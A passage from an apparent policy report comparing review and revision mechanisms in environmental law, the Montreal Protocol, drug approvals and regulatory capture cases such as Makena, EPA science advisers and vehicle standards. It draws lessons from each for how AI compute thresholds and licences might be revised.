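The Clean Air Act has separate rules for toxic air pollutants such as benzene and mercury. From 1970, EPA had to find that a substance was hazardous and list it before setting a health-based limit. A capability trigger would also need an official finding of danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that EPA listed only eight substances in twenty years and finished standards for seven. The risk assessments were difficult, particularly for carcinogens with no known safe level.

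In 1990 Congress stopped waiting for EPA to make findings and listed 189 pollutants in the law. It told EPA to base the limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved. EPA can still add a pollutant by making a finding, but it has added only one since 1990, in 2022, and removed four. An AI clause that took effect only after a regulator declared a model dangerous could also be triggered rarely. Listing the dangers in advance would be harder for AI than it was for known chemicals, because drafters cannot list the capabilities of models that nobody has built.

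EPA must review the limits on toxic pollutants in two ways. At least every eight years, it must check whether better pollution controls have become available. It must also check once, within the first eight years, whether the remaining risk to health is acceptable, except for smaller polluters under a less strict standard. In the technology review, EPA asks roughly what an AI regulator might ask about safeguards, namely whether the industry can now do better at a reasonable cost.

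EPA has also missed many of these deadlines. *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examined three core Clean Air Act programmes, including air toxics. It found that EPA had issued 196 of 200 rules late since 1993, by an average of 2,072 days, or almost six years. Another 212 duties were still overdue, by an average of 2,147 days and rising. The think tank opposes much of what EPA does, but these figures only compare dates. In March 2017 a federal court ordered EPA to finish overdue reviews for 20 categories of polluters by 2020, and EPA then completed many of them.

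A bill introduced in the current Congress would remove citizen suits from this part of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2026, EPA repealed its 2024 mercury rule for coal-fired power plants, and a Senate attempt to overturn the repeal failed.

### Plans that name a measurement and a response

Agencies that manage rivers, forests and wildlife often promise "adaptive management", which means acting on a plan, monitoring the results and adjusting the plan. Nie and Schultz (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, examine a stricter version in which the agency commits in advance to a particular action if monitoring shows a particular result. Such a trigger makes it possible to hold the agency to its promise, but it also reduces the agency's freedom to respond to something the planners did not foresee.

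Many plans lack such commitments. Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, read every federal court opinion on the subject published up to the start of 2015. The commonest faults that judges found were unclear objectives, missing thresholds and no defined action once a threshold was crossed. Judges rejected some of these plans, but American law leaves agencies a good deal of discretion, so others survived. (Plans that nobody challenged may be better or worse than the ones in court.)

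In 2007, a federal judge in California rejected a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small fish, from the pumps that supply farms and cities with water. The plan had triggers, including measurements of where the fish were, but crossing one only brought together a group of biologists, whose advice the water managers could decline. The yearly recommendations under California's SB 53 are just as easy to decline.

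The shortage rules for the Colorado River are a clearer example of a trigger that worked as written:

- **Indicator:** the level of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the United States, that officials forecast each August for the following 1 January.
- **Threshold:** 1,075 feet above sea level, with deeper cuts at lower levels.
- **Action:** smaller deliveries to Arizona and Nevada, with matching cuts for Mexico under a separate agreement.
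- **Result:** the August 2021 forecast fell below the threshold, and the first cuts began in January 2022.

Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet of water, about 18% of its yearly share. The cuts hurt farmers badly, but nobody cancelled them. The states had negotiated them in advance, in 2007 and again in 2019, and each probably feared losing more if the agreement collapsed. Congress had no such agreement to protect when it overrode the cuts in doctors' fees.

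But the cuts, about 613,000 acre-feet for 2022 including Mexico's, were far too small. In June 2022 the head of the federal water agency told the Senate that the river's users had to save another two to four million acre-feet the next year. The negotiators had chosen a good indicator but underestimated how fast the river would dry. An AI clause with a fixed response could fail in the same way if its trigger fired on time but imposed a testing rule suited to models from several years earlier.

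### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the strongest case for planned revision. It initially required only a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and a freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers. It also included two provisions for strengthening the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol requires governments to reassess its controls at least every four years and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. Governments can also "adjust" the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They try for consensus but may fall back on a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments.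 Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Governments have agreed seven sets of adjustments:

| Year and place | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1990, London | Full phase-out of CFCs and halons by 2000 in developed countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Those dates moved forward to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons |
| 1995, Vienna | A phase-out date for the pesticide methyl bromide, and tighter limits on HCFCs, the interim substitutes for CFCs |
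| 1997, Montreal | Methyl bromide phase-out moved from 2010 to 2005 in developed countries |
| 1999, Beijing | Tighter limits on production meant for developing countries' basic needs |
| 2007, Montreal | HCFC phase-out in developing countries moved from 2040 to 2030 |
| 2018, Quito | Small exemptions for HCFCs, for example in existing fire-protection equipment |

All but the last tightened the rules. Countries have ended almost all production of the original chemicals. The treaty's scientific panel projected in its 2022 assessment that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

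The adjustment procedure made this quicker, but it worked in favourable conditions. Chemical companies found affordable substitutes for most uses, and those that made the substitutes could profit from an earlier ban. A few companies made most of the CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. Officials could count production in tonnes, and scientists could check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

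AI shares some of these conditions. Few companies train the most advanced models, and fewer still make the chips. Training compute can be counted, though less reliably than tonnes of a chemical, and air samples can't reveal an undeclared model. But AI has no cheap substitute that offers the same benefits without the dangerous capabilities, so companies have less reason to welcome a stricter limit. Governments also agreed that the ozone limits should end at or near zero, so at each review they only had to decide how fast to get there. In a review of an AI threshold, they would first have to decide whether to raise or lower it.

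### Whether the right to sue explains the difference

The records suggest that review duties which outsiders can enforce produce late reviews, as happened with ozone and particles. Duties that nobody can enforce often seem to produce no review at all, which fits the unconfirmed review promises in McCray and colleagues' study.

Whether a review happens does not always depend on whether a court can enforce it. EPA has not reviewed the carbon monoxide standard for 15 years, although anybody affected could have sued. Section 610 reviews have also been missed despite a right to sue. If nobody uses that right, it seems to have no more effect than an unenforceable promise. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels have reported about every four years, although no court could compel them, because governments wanted the reports and the panels were already in place to write them. In Britain, the environment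 department cleared most of its backlog under public criticism alone.

The right to sue can make an agency hold a review its officials don't want, but only as long as somebody outside the agency wants one. It also doesn't guarantee a better rule, since EPA finished an ozone review in 1993 on a court's schedule and left the standard unchanged.

Delays would also be a problem for an AI law that relied on lawsuits. A four-year delay matters more for AI models, which developers replace within months, than for ozone, which harms lungs in the same way it did in 1980. A drafter could let a public auditor ask a court for a deadline after, say, 60 days, without waiting for a company or campaign group that would benefit from a review. The auditor would have less of a stake in whether the threshold rose or fell, though the legislature that pays the auditor might have a stake in it.

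## Drug approvals that depend on later evidence

A lawsuit over an overdue air-quality review can at best make an agency reconsider its rule. Medicines regulators have more power over companies, because nobody may sell a new drug without their permission. They can approve a promising drug early on condition that the company runs further trials, and withdraw the approval if those trials fail. American regulators have done this since 1992 and European ones since 2006.

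### The 2012 proposal and the European pilot

Regulators traditionally make a single yes-or-no decision about a drug. *Adaptive licensing* (2012), by Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and colleagues, criticised this approach because an experimental treatment supposedly becomes a fully tested one at the moment of approval. Eichler and colleagues wanted to spread the decision over several rounds:

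1. The company, the regulator and the bodies that pay for drugs agree in advance which studies will follow approval.
2. The regulator approves the drug for a small group of patients, usually people with few other options, after small early trials.
3. The company gathers more evidence, from further trials and from the records of patients who take the drug.
4. The regulator widens or narrows the approval to fit the results, and the cycle starts again.

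This is planned adaptation applied to one product. (Kenneth Oye, one of the three authors of the study of planned adaptation discussed earlier, also worked on the follow-up paper about adaptive licensing.)

That follow-up, *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015), argues that each year of waiting deprives one year's patients of their chance of treatment, whether the disease kills in months or decades. In an invented example, 10,000 patients a year pass the point where a drug could help them, and the drug would save one in ten if it works. A three-year wait for better evidence would then lead to 3,000 preventable deaths. If the drug doesn't work, the same wait would spare 30,000 people a useless and possibly harmful treatment. Under adaptive licensing, the expected benefits would still have to outweigh the expected risks at every stage, but the regulator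 would accept more uncertainty about both at the start.

The EMA tested staged approval in a pilot that ran from March 2014 to 2016. According to EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, companies submitted 62 drug development programmes and the agency chose 18 for detailed meetings. Seven reached formal advice. The agency considered most of the proposals unsuitable and told the companies to take the ordinary route. The pilot created no new kind of licence, and it ended before any of its drugs reached the market, so it couldn't show whether the approach works.

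The companies' plans for gathering later evidence were a weak point. Prescrire's *EMA's report on adaptive pathways* (2016), a joint statement by drug bulletins and other critics, quotes the EMA's admission that most plans for using data from ordinary patients were "vague". The German institute IQWiG objected that the agency had published no details of the seven programmes, according to Medical Xpress (2016). *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation*, written by the group that developed the proposal, describes the pilot more favourably, as an example of moving an idea from theory into action.

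Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016), in *“Adaptive pathways” to drug authorisation*, made the fullest case against the scheme. They put the chance that a drug approved on mid-stage evidence is unsafe or ineffective at about 50%, because nearly half of the drugs that succeed in mid-stage trials fail in the larger trials that follow. They also pointed out that companies often finish follow-up studies late and that doctors can be slow to give up a treatment after unfavourable evidence emerges. One of their examples is bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug that the EMA approved in 2014 although trial data indicated a fivefold increase in the risk of death. The agency did not require the results of the follow-up study until 2022.

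The 50% estimate is probably too pessimistic for early approvals, because regulators can choose the drugs with the best early results. The records of the two existing schemes are better evidence.

### How the two existing schemes work

Researchers usually have to compare two large groups of patients for years to find out whether a cancer drug prolongs life, but they can treat a hundred patients and see from their scans within months whether it shrinks tumours. Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

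Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious disease if its effect on a surrogate measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while it sells the drug. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If not, the FDA can withdraw the approval, or the company can give it up. Each decision applies to one use of a drug, so a drug may lose approval for lung cancer and keep it for skin cancer.

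The European scheme, conditional marketing authorisation, follows the same steps. EMA's report on the scheme's first ten years, *Conditional marketing authorisation*, lists four requirements. The drug's benefits must outweigh its risks, the company must be likely to supply the missing data, patients must have an unmet need, and the value of having the drug now must exceed the risk of acting on incomplete evidence.

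A European conditional licence expires after one year unless the authorities renew it, while an American accelerated approval continues until somebody ends it. If this difference in defaults matters as much as theory implies, companies with European licences should deliver their evidence more promptly.

### How often the evidence is late

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined the FDA's accelerated approval programme after the agency's disputed 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022) covers 278 applications that the FDA's main drug centre approved between 1992 and 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four applications had trials that were five to almost twelve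 years late.

The true rate of lateness could be higher, because the count omits trials that finished late and includes the other 69 applications, none of which had an overdue trial yet.

Companies can earn a great deal while a trial is overdue. The US public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome studied the timing of trials for drugs approved from 2012 to 2021 and wrote that "drug manufacturers face few consequences for delays", according to HCPLive.

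The EMA's figures for its first ten years look better. Companies generally met their due dates and submitted 20 of 61 sets of data more than a month early. But some of those dates had changed. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) tracked 69 study obligations for 26 medicines and found that regulators changed 27 of the obligations (39%) after approval. Davis and colleagues cite research in which half of the European follow-up studies finished after substantial delays.

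The newest European data come from *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026), which covers all 26 cancer medicines conditionally approved in those six years. In March 2025, 14 of them were still conditional. Ten of the 14 had not yet reached their last due date for further evidence. Regulators had given the companies a median of almost four years, and more than five years for nine of the medicines. The other four of the 14 had passed their last due date without a final decision, one of them by three years.

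Ten medicines had received a standard licence, four before the last due date and six between about seven and 15 months after it, though regulators also need time to assess the results. The yearly expiry date may have helped, but generous and movable deadlines could produce the same record.

### What happened to the approvals

Two American studies tracked what happened to cancer drugs after accelerated approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covered all 166 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covered 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with at least five years of follow-up. The table compares these approvals with the two European groups.

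| Approvals | Followed until | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 166 cancer approvals, 1992–2022 | August 2024 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| US, 46 cancer approvals, 2013–2017 | At least five years after approval | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| EU, 30 medicines of all kinds, 2006–2016 | June 2016 | 37% | 7% | 57% |
| EU, 26 cancer medicines, 2017–2022 | March 2025 | 38% | 8% | 54% |

Regulators do withdraw drugs, a clearer result than most review duties in other fields have produced. About one in five American cancer approvals has been withdrawn. The European share is lower, partly because the authorities had followed many of the medicines for only a few years.

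Europe's yearly expiry date has rarely ended a licence. The authorities revoked or suspended none of the first 30 licences, though the makers of two pandemic flu vaccines gave theirs up for commercial reasons. In the later group, one company asked to withdraw its drug, and only belantamab mafodotin, a treatment for bone marrow cancer, left the scheme after a recommendation not to renew, making it one medicine out of 56. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* also observes that conditional licences should be reversible but in practice barely are. Idaho's legislators similarly renewed the state's expiring regulations more or less automatically.

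A converted approval doesn't necessarily mean that the drug helps patients live longer or better. According to the main results from Liu and colleagues, reproduced in Maestro Database (2024), confirmatory trials showed no improvement in survival or quality of life in 19 of the 46 cases (41%). Results were still missing in another seven, and the remaining 20 (43%) had a demonstrated benefit. Oncology Nursing News' *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit* gives the share without a benefit as 57%, which includes the seven cases with missing results.

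Some drugs won full approval because the FDA accepted a second surrogate measure as confirmation of the first. Liu and colleagues examined 48 conversions to full approval and found that 29 relied on surrogate measures. European regulators have been no stricter. *The Role of Regulator-Imposed Post-Approval Studies in Health Technology Assessments* covers 36 drugs with conditional licences from 2006 to 2018. Only nine had a required follow-up study whose main measure was a clinical outcome.

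Tibau and colleagues found a proven survival gain for 34 of the 102 approvals that the FDA converted, and better quality of life in 14 of the 35 trials that reported on it. A drug without a proven survival gain may still help patients, because those in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a difference. On a European scale that combines survival, side effects and quality of life, 47% of the confirmatory trials that could be rated showed a high benefit and 23% a low one.

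The strongest evidence for early approval comes from *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that 178,708 Medicare patients took drugs during the early-access period for 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. Of these patients, 17% took drugs for uses whose approval the company or the FDA later withdrew, and 45% took drugs for uses with a proven survival gain. Early access added about 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year of life.

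Three approvals, for two lung cancer drugs and one melanoma drug, accounted for 68% of the years gained. The total is approximate because it depends on a model that extends trial results to patients outside the trials. Waiting for complete evidence on every drug would have delayed these three, but a regulator could have kept them and avoided part of the cost of the others by withdrawing failures faster.

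### Makena

The history of Makena shows how long it can take to withdraw a drug after evidence against it emerges. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already given birth prematurely. According to Indian Health Service (2023), this was an accelerated approval. An early trial had found fewer premature births, and the FDA expected this to mean healthier babies.

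The confirmatory results for Makena arrived in 2019, eight years after approval, and showed that the drug did not work, BioPharma Dive reports. A long argument followed over whether it might still help some groups of women. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the maker kept Makena on the market, and the hearing did not take place until October 2022. A panel of outside experts then voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, according to WNYC's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth*.

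The panel could only advise. The hearing's chair sent her recommendations to the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist in January 2023, in Witten (2023), *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*. Covis, which owned Makena, then stopped opposing withdrawal but asked to delay it. The commissioner and chief scientist refused and ended the approval on 6 April 2023. FDA announced that, from that day, nobody could lawfully distribute Makena or its generic copies across state lines.

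Makena was on the market for twelve years, about four of them after the trial had failed. The final decision to withdraw it came two and a half years after withdrawal was first proposed (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). In terms of the five steps a revision clause has to complete, the condition was met in 2019 and officials recognised it in 2020, but the review and the change took until 2023.

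Makena was the only approved drug for its purpose, so if it did help a small group of women, immediate withdrawal would have harmed them. Fortune (2023) reports that Covis wanted to keep selling it while it ran more studies. But the company also earned money for as long as the dispute lasted. Although the company had to convince the FDA to get the drug approved, the law then required the FDA to make its case over the company's objections before it could end the sales.

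Belantamab mafodotin left the European scheme more quickly, in December 2023, a little over three years after its approval. One case on each side is weak evidence, but a licence that needs renewal at least leaves the company responsible for justifying it.

### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, while the Makena decision was pending, Congress gave the FDA more power over confirmatory trials. The agency may now require a trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or to start within a set time after approval. Companies must report on the trials' progress every six months, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Congress also simplified the process for withdrawing approval when a company doesn't meet its commitments.

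Studies like that of Tibau and colleagues support requiring companies to start confirmatory trials early. Conversion to full approval took a median of 2.8 years when a confirmatory trial was already running at approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. But companies may start early with the drugs they have most confidence in. Drugs with a proven survival gain also reached full approval faster, in 2.2 years instead of 3.7, so some of the gap probably comes from the quality of the drugs.

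The reform can also shorten the typical time to conversion only slightly. Of the 102 converted approvals, 81 already had trials running when the drug was approved. Even if the other 21 had converted as fast as these, the overall median would have fallen only from 3.1 years to about 2.8. The main benefit would go to patients taking the drugs that are slowest to convert, who are most exposed to an unproven treatment.

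Little is known yet about the reform's effect. An FDA spokesperson said it allows the agency to withdraw approvals "more quickly", according to Medical Xpress (2024), but that describes the agency's power and is not evidence of faster withdrawals. Drugs approved in 2023 have had only about three years to finish their trials, about as long as conversion usually takes, and the cohort studies mostly cover older approvals.

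Withdrawals of accelerated approvals sped up before the reform, so when results arrive, researchers will have to separate its effects from that earlier change. By 2022, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of all accelerated approvals in the inspector general's count, or about 36. Half of those withdrawals dated from January 2021 or later, so about as many approvals had ended in a year and a half as in the previous 28 years. The old law was still in force, so the new powers can't explain the increase, though closer public attention might.

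AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports Liu and colleagues' finding that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Part of this fall is an artefact, because a withdrawal ten years after a 2017 approval could not appear in a study published in 2024. The same artefact cannot explain why the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years over the same period.

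Faster confirmation also doesn't correct a poor initial decision. HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, examined 24 drugs and identified concerns about three. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or its outside advisers. Two are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late.

### Deadlines for the regulator

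The trial deadlines put pressure on companies, and the FDA is under pressure from deadlines of its own. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency has had to reach decisions within fixed periods.

Daniel Carpenter and colleagues at Harvard studied the effect in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review. Approvals had not bunched like this in the four decades before the 1992 law. MM+M, a trade magazine, reports that serious safety problems later emerged with 14% of 97 drugs approved in those two months, compared with 3% of 216 others.

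Those percentages amount to about 14 drugs in the first group and six in the second, so a few different outcomes would noticeably change the comparison. Reviewers may also decide simple cases early and leave difficult ones until the deadline, in which case the drugs approved last would have had more problems anyway. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the finding and was preparing a rebuttal. The bunching is harder to dismiss than the safety difference, because it appeared only after Congress introduced the deadlines.

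An AI regulator with a fixed period for deciding on a threshold, such as the 90 days suggested earlier, could similarly be tempted to make whatever decision it could finish in time. In a review of an existing rule, that decision would usually be to change nothing. The Harvard researchers suggested more staff and less rigid deadlines. An AI law could allow one extension if the regulator published its reasons, which would ease the time pressure without letting the regulator postpone a review indefinitely.

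### What an AI licence could borrow

Most AI laws don't require developers to hold a licence that regulators could withdraw. Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a developer can release a general-purpose model without prior permission. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the EU market, but it has to build a case first, as the FDA did with Makena. A licensing requirement would shift the burden of making a case to the developer.

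The drug schemes would be too slow to copy directly. A typical confirmatory trial takes about three years, and a developer would have replaced the model several times by then. Withdrawal is also less effective for AI. The FDA can stop shipments of a drug, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, so conditions that apply after its release achieve little.

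The requirement to have a trial under way before approval fits AI much better. A regulator could refuse permission until outside testers had access to the model and a timetable for testing it. Capability tests can be quick by medical standards. The British AI Security Institute published its results on OpenAI's Astra three months after the model's release, so a regulator deciding whether to renew a six-month licence could have used them.

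AI regulation also depends on surrogates. Training compute stands in for capability, and capability tests stand in for harm, but AI laws rarely require anyone to check whether these surrogates are good predictors. Drug law does require this check, although regulators have often accepted another surrogate in its place. An AI law could specify which real outcomes to check them against, such as the number of company break-ins in which attackers used a licensed model. This would work for common harms, but not for a catastrophe that a model might cause once in ten years, because a regulator cannot wait for the event to confirm the test.

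Revising a conditional licence changes the permission for one product but not the rule itself. The FDA withdrew dozens of approvals under a programme that began in 1992, but it could not insist on earlier trials until Congress passed an ordinary act thirty years later. An AI law with licences would therefore still need a revision clause. If the regulator had to publish how each early licensing decision turned out, those results could provide some of the evidence for revising the law. Naci and colleagues had to search approval letters, trial registries, company press releases and industry news to trace the confirmatory trials for 90 cancer approvals.

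## Who steers a review once it has begun

When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against its advisers' recommendation, critics accused the agency of serving the drug's maker instead of patients. Many reviews that end well for an industry attract the same accusation. It is hard to prove, because officials can honestly reach a decision that also suits the industry.

### What counts as capture

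Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a strict standard. (Daniel Carpenter also led the study of FDA deadlines described in the previous section.) By their definition, capture repeatedly moves regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, and the industry brings this about on purpose. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

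- say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for others to prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Much of the classic evidence fails the third test. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because he expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it contains only an interested observer's prediction.

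An unchanged rule doesn't prove industry influence either. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large firms no longer wanted changes to a workplace rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He presumed that this cost kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because American law makes any change difficult, or because the public supports it.

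Developers would have captured a review of the European Commission's compute threshold only if they had worked to make the threshold serve them at the expense of the law's purpose, and had succeeded. Suppose the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If developers had argued for this openly and persuaded officials on the merits, that would be ordinary lobbying. If new commissioners had taken office intending to lighten regulation, the cause would be a change of government. If officials had relied on a developer's sound data because nobody else had any, they would have made an honest decision with the evidence available. If the threshold instead stayed at 10^25 because nobody looked at it, that would be neglect.

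Capture also has degrees. Suppose a testing rule would bring the public a net benefit of $10 million a year, but the industry gets it weakened until the benefit is $4 million. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no rule. If the weakened rule left the public worse off than no rule, the capture would be strong. Early theorists worried mostly about established companies using strict rules to block competitors. Recent complaints more often concern what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules loosened or left unenforced.

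No study gives a general rate of captured reviews. The main obstacle to measuring one is the first test, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 goals. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could use the statute's stated purpose as the standard. This works fairly well for the Clean Air Act, which puts health first, but less well for the EU's AI Act, which aims both to promote the use of AI and to protect people from it.

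The third test is also difficult, since companies rarely publish their intentions. Carpenter and Moss think the strongest American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted the entry of new airlines for decades, but even there they find the proof of industry intent and action incomplete. Researchers can more easily record who takes part in a decision, what they ask for and whether the rule changes in that direction. These records measure influence, which is necessary for capture but does not prove it.

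### Who takes part and what changes

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) counted contacts between EPA and outside groups concerning 90 rules on toxic air pollutants issued between 1994 and 2009. EPA had logged many contacts from before it published each draft, although the law did not require it to, so the study covers a stage that most others miss.

| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
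|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the draft | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the draft | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which the group commented | 100% | 48% |

EPA needed the companies because they knew how their plants worked. It exchanged about 86 more letters per rule with them through formal requests for information. But early contact also lets a company frame the question. One corporate official told the researcher Cary Coglianese about spending some nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, which the company gave EPA before the agency had started its own.

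Of the significant changes EPA made to its draft rules after the comment period, 83% weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of requests to weaken a rule and more than half of requests to strengthen one. These figures are less reliable than the counts of contacts, because student coders often disagreed about which changes strengthened a rule and the study assumed that every weakening came from industry. The study also could not separate large changes from small ones. EPA may have had a legal reason to prefer deletions, since people can challenge a new requirement in court if the draft gave them no chance to comment on it.

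*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found a similar result in almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when business supplied a larger share of the comments.

Other evidence suggests that business has less influence. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that historians often credit major policy changes to advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, although business groups are far more numerous. A Cato Institute review of the book *Lobbying and Policy Change* notes its finding that money and lobbyists had little relation to who won. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the time when agencies referred to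 comments, they made no change to the binding text.

These results probably differ because historians write about prominent laws, which attract many organised groups, whereas a rule on emissions from boat factories attracts mostly boat builders. A review of a compute threshold would be as technical as the boat rule, but AI would be a prominent political issue at the time, so opponents of the AI industry might well take part.

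Most of the evidence on donations and expiring tax breaks comes from people involved in the trade, such as the lobbyist quoted earlier. Their remarks show a motive and an opportunity. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare beneficiaries' donations in years when a tax break was about to expire with their donations in other years, then check whether the donations changed any votes.

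### EPA's science advisers, 2017 to 2020

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from its advisory committees. He said the grants created a conflict of interest, but the ban did not cover scientists with industry funding. A year later his successor, Andrew Wheeler, dissolved a panel of about 20 specialists who had been helping the main air-quality committee review the particle standard. That left seven people to assess the research. Their chair was a consultant whose earlier work the American Petroleum Institute had helped fund.

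The committee told EPA in 2019 that it lacked some of the necessary expertise and asked the agency to reinstate the panel. Wheeler appointed a pool of consultants instead. The dismissed specialists met on their own and recommended lowering the yearly limit from 12 micrograms to between 8 and 10. EPA's staff also concluded that the evidence called the limit into question. The committee split, and in December 2020 EPA kept the limit at 12, as industry groups had asked.

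EPA's leaders changed who gave the advice and then made a decision that industry favoured, against their own staff's assessment. GAO found that when EPA appointed advisers in 2018, it skipped the step of documenting why staff thought the candidates were the best qualified. Federal courts ruled against the grant ban in early 2020, mainly because EPA had not explained it properly.

The claim that industry brought about the changes is still an allegation. Pruitt had worked closely with energy companies as Oklahoma's attorney general, and *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that he had sent EPA a letter written by an oil company's lawyers. That history makes the allegation plausible, but the letter concerned a different decision. Pruitt and Wheeler also served a president who had campaigned on cutting environmental rules, and they might have made the same changes without any request from industry.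 When the presidency changed in 2021, the new head of EPA dismissed the whole committee and appointed the one that later backed a lower limit.

### The mid-term evaluation of vehicle standards

In 2012, EPA set greenhouse gas standards for cars up to model year 2025 and promised to re-examine the standards for model years 2022 to 2025 by April 2018. This mid-term evaluation was a revision clause triggered by a date. EPA finished it early, in January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, and concluded that the standards should stay. It estimated that they would add about $875 to the price of a car and save the buyer more than that in fuel.

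On 21 February the main carmakers' association asked Pruitt to withdraw the decision. The administration announced in March that it would reopen the evaluation. In April 2018 EPA concluded that the same standards were too strict, citing low fuel prices, weak demand for electric cars and the carmakers' own submissions. In 2020 the government cut the required improvement from about 5% a year to 1.5%.

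Industry action and intent are well documented here, since the carmakers made their request in writing and got what they asked for within weeks. Whether the looser standards served the public interest is harder to settle. In 2020 the government itself estimated that they brought a net loss if future costs and benefits were discounted by 3% a year and a net gain if they were discounted by 7%, and economists use both rates.

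The outcome also went further than many carmakers wanted. In June 2019, 17 of them urged President Trump to compromise with California, which had its own standards, and four soon made a separate deal with the state. *The New York Times* reported that Marathon Petroleum, an oil refiner, had campaigned quietly for the rollback. Refiners sell more when cars burn more fuel, so they had a clearer interest than the carmakers in a large rollback. Carpenter and Moss allow that groups other than the regulated industry can capture a rule, but it is hard to tell how much Marathon's campaign added to what the administration already planned.

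Neither evaluation was late, but the timing of both was open to suspicion. The carmakers complained that EPA had rushed the first one to finish it before the change of president, and they had a point, because the agency gave the public only 30 days to comment. The fixed deadline did not prevent this, since it set the latest date for a decision but not the earliest.

### Aduhelm

Biogen stopped two large trials of Aduhelm in March 2019 because the drug seemed unlikely to work. It then analysed more of the data and found signs of a benefit at the highest dose in one trial but not the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked outside advisers whether the trial with those signs could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. In June 2021 the agency gave the drug accelerated approval anyway, because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds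 up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and three advisers then resigned.

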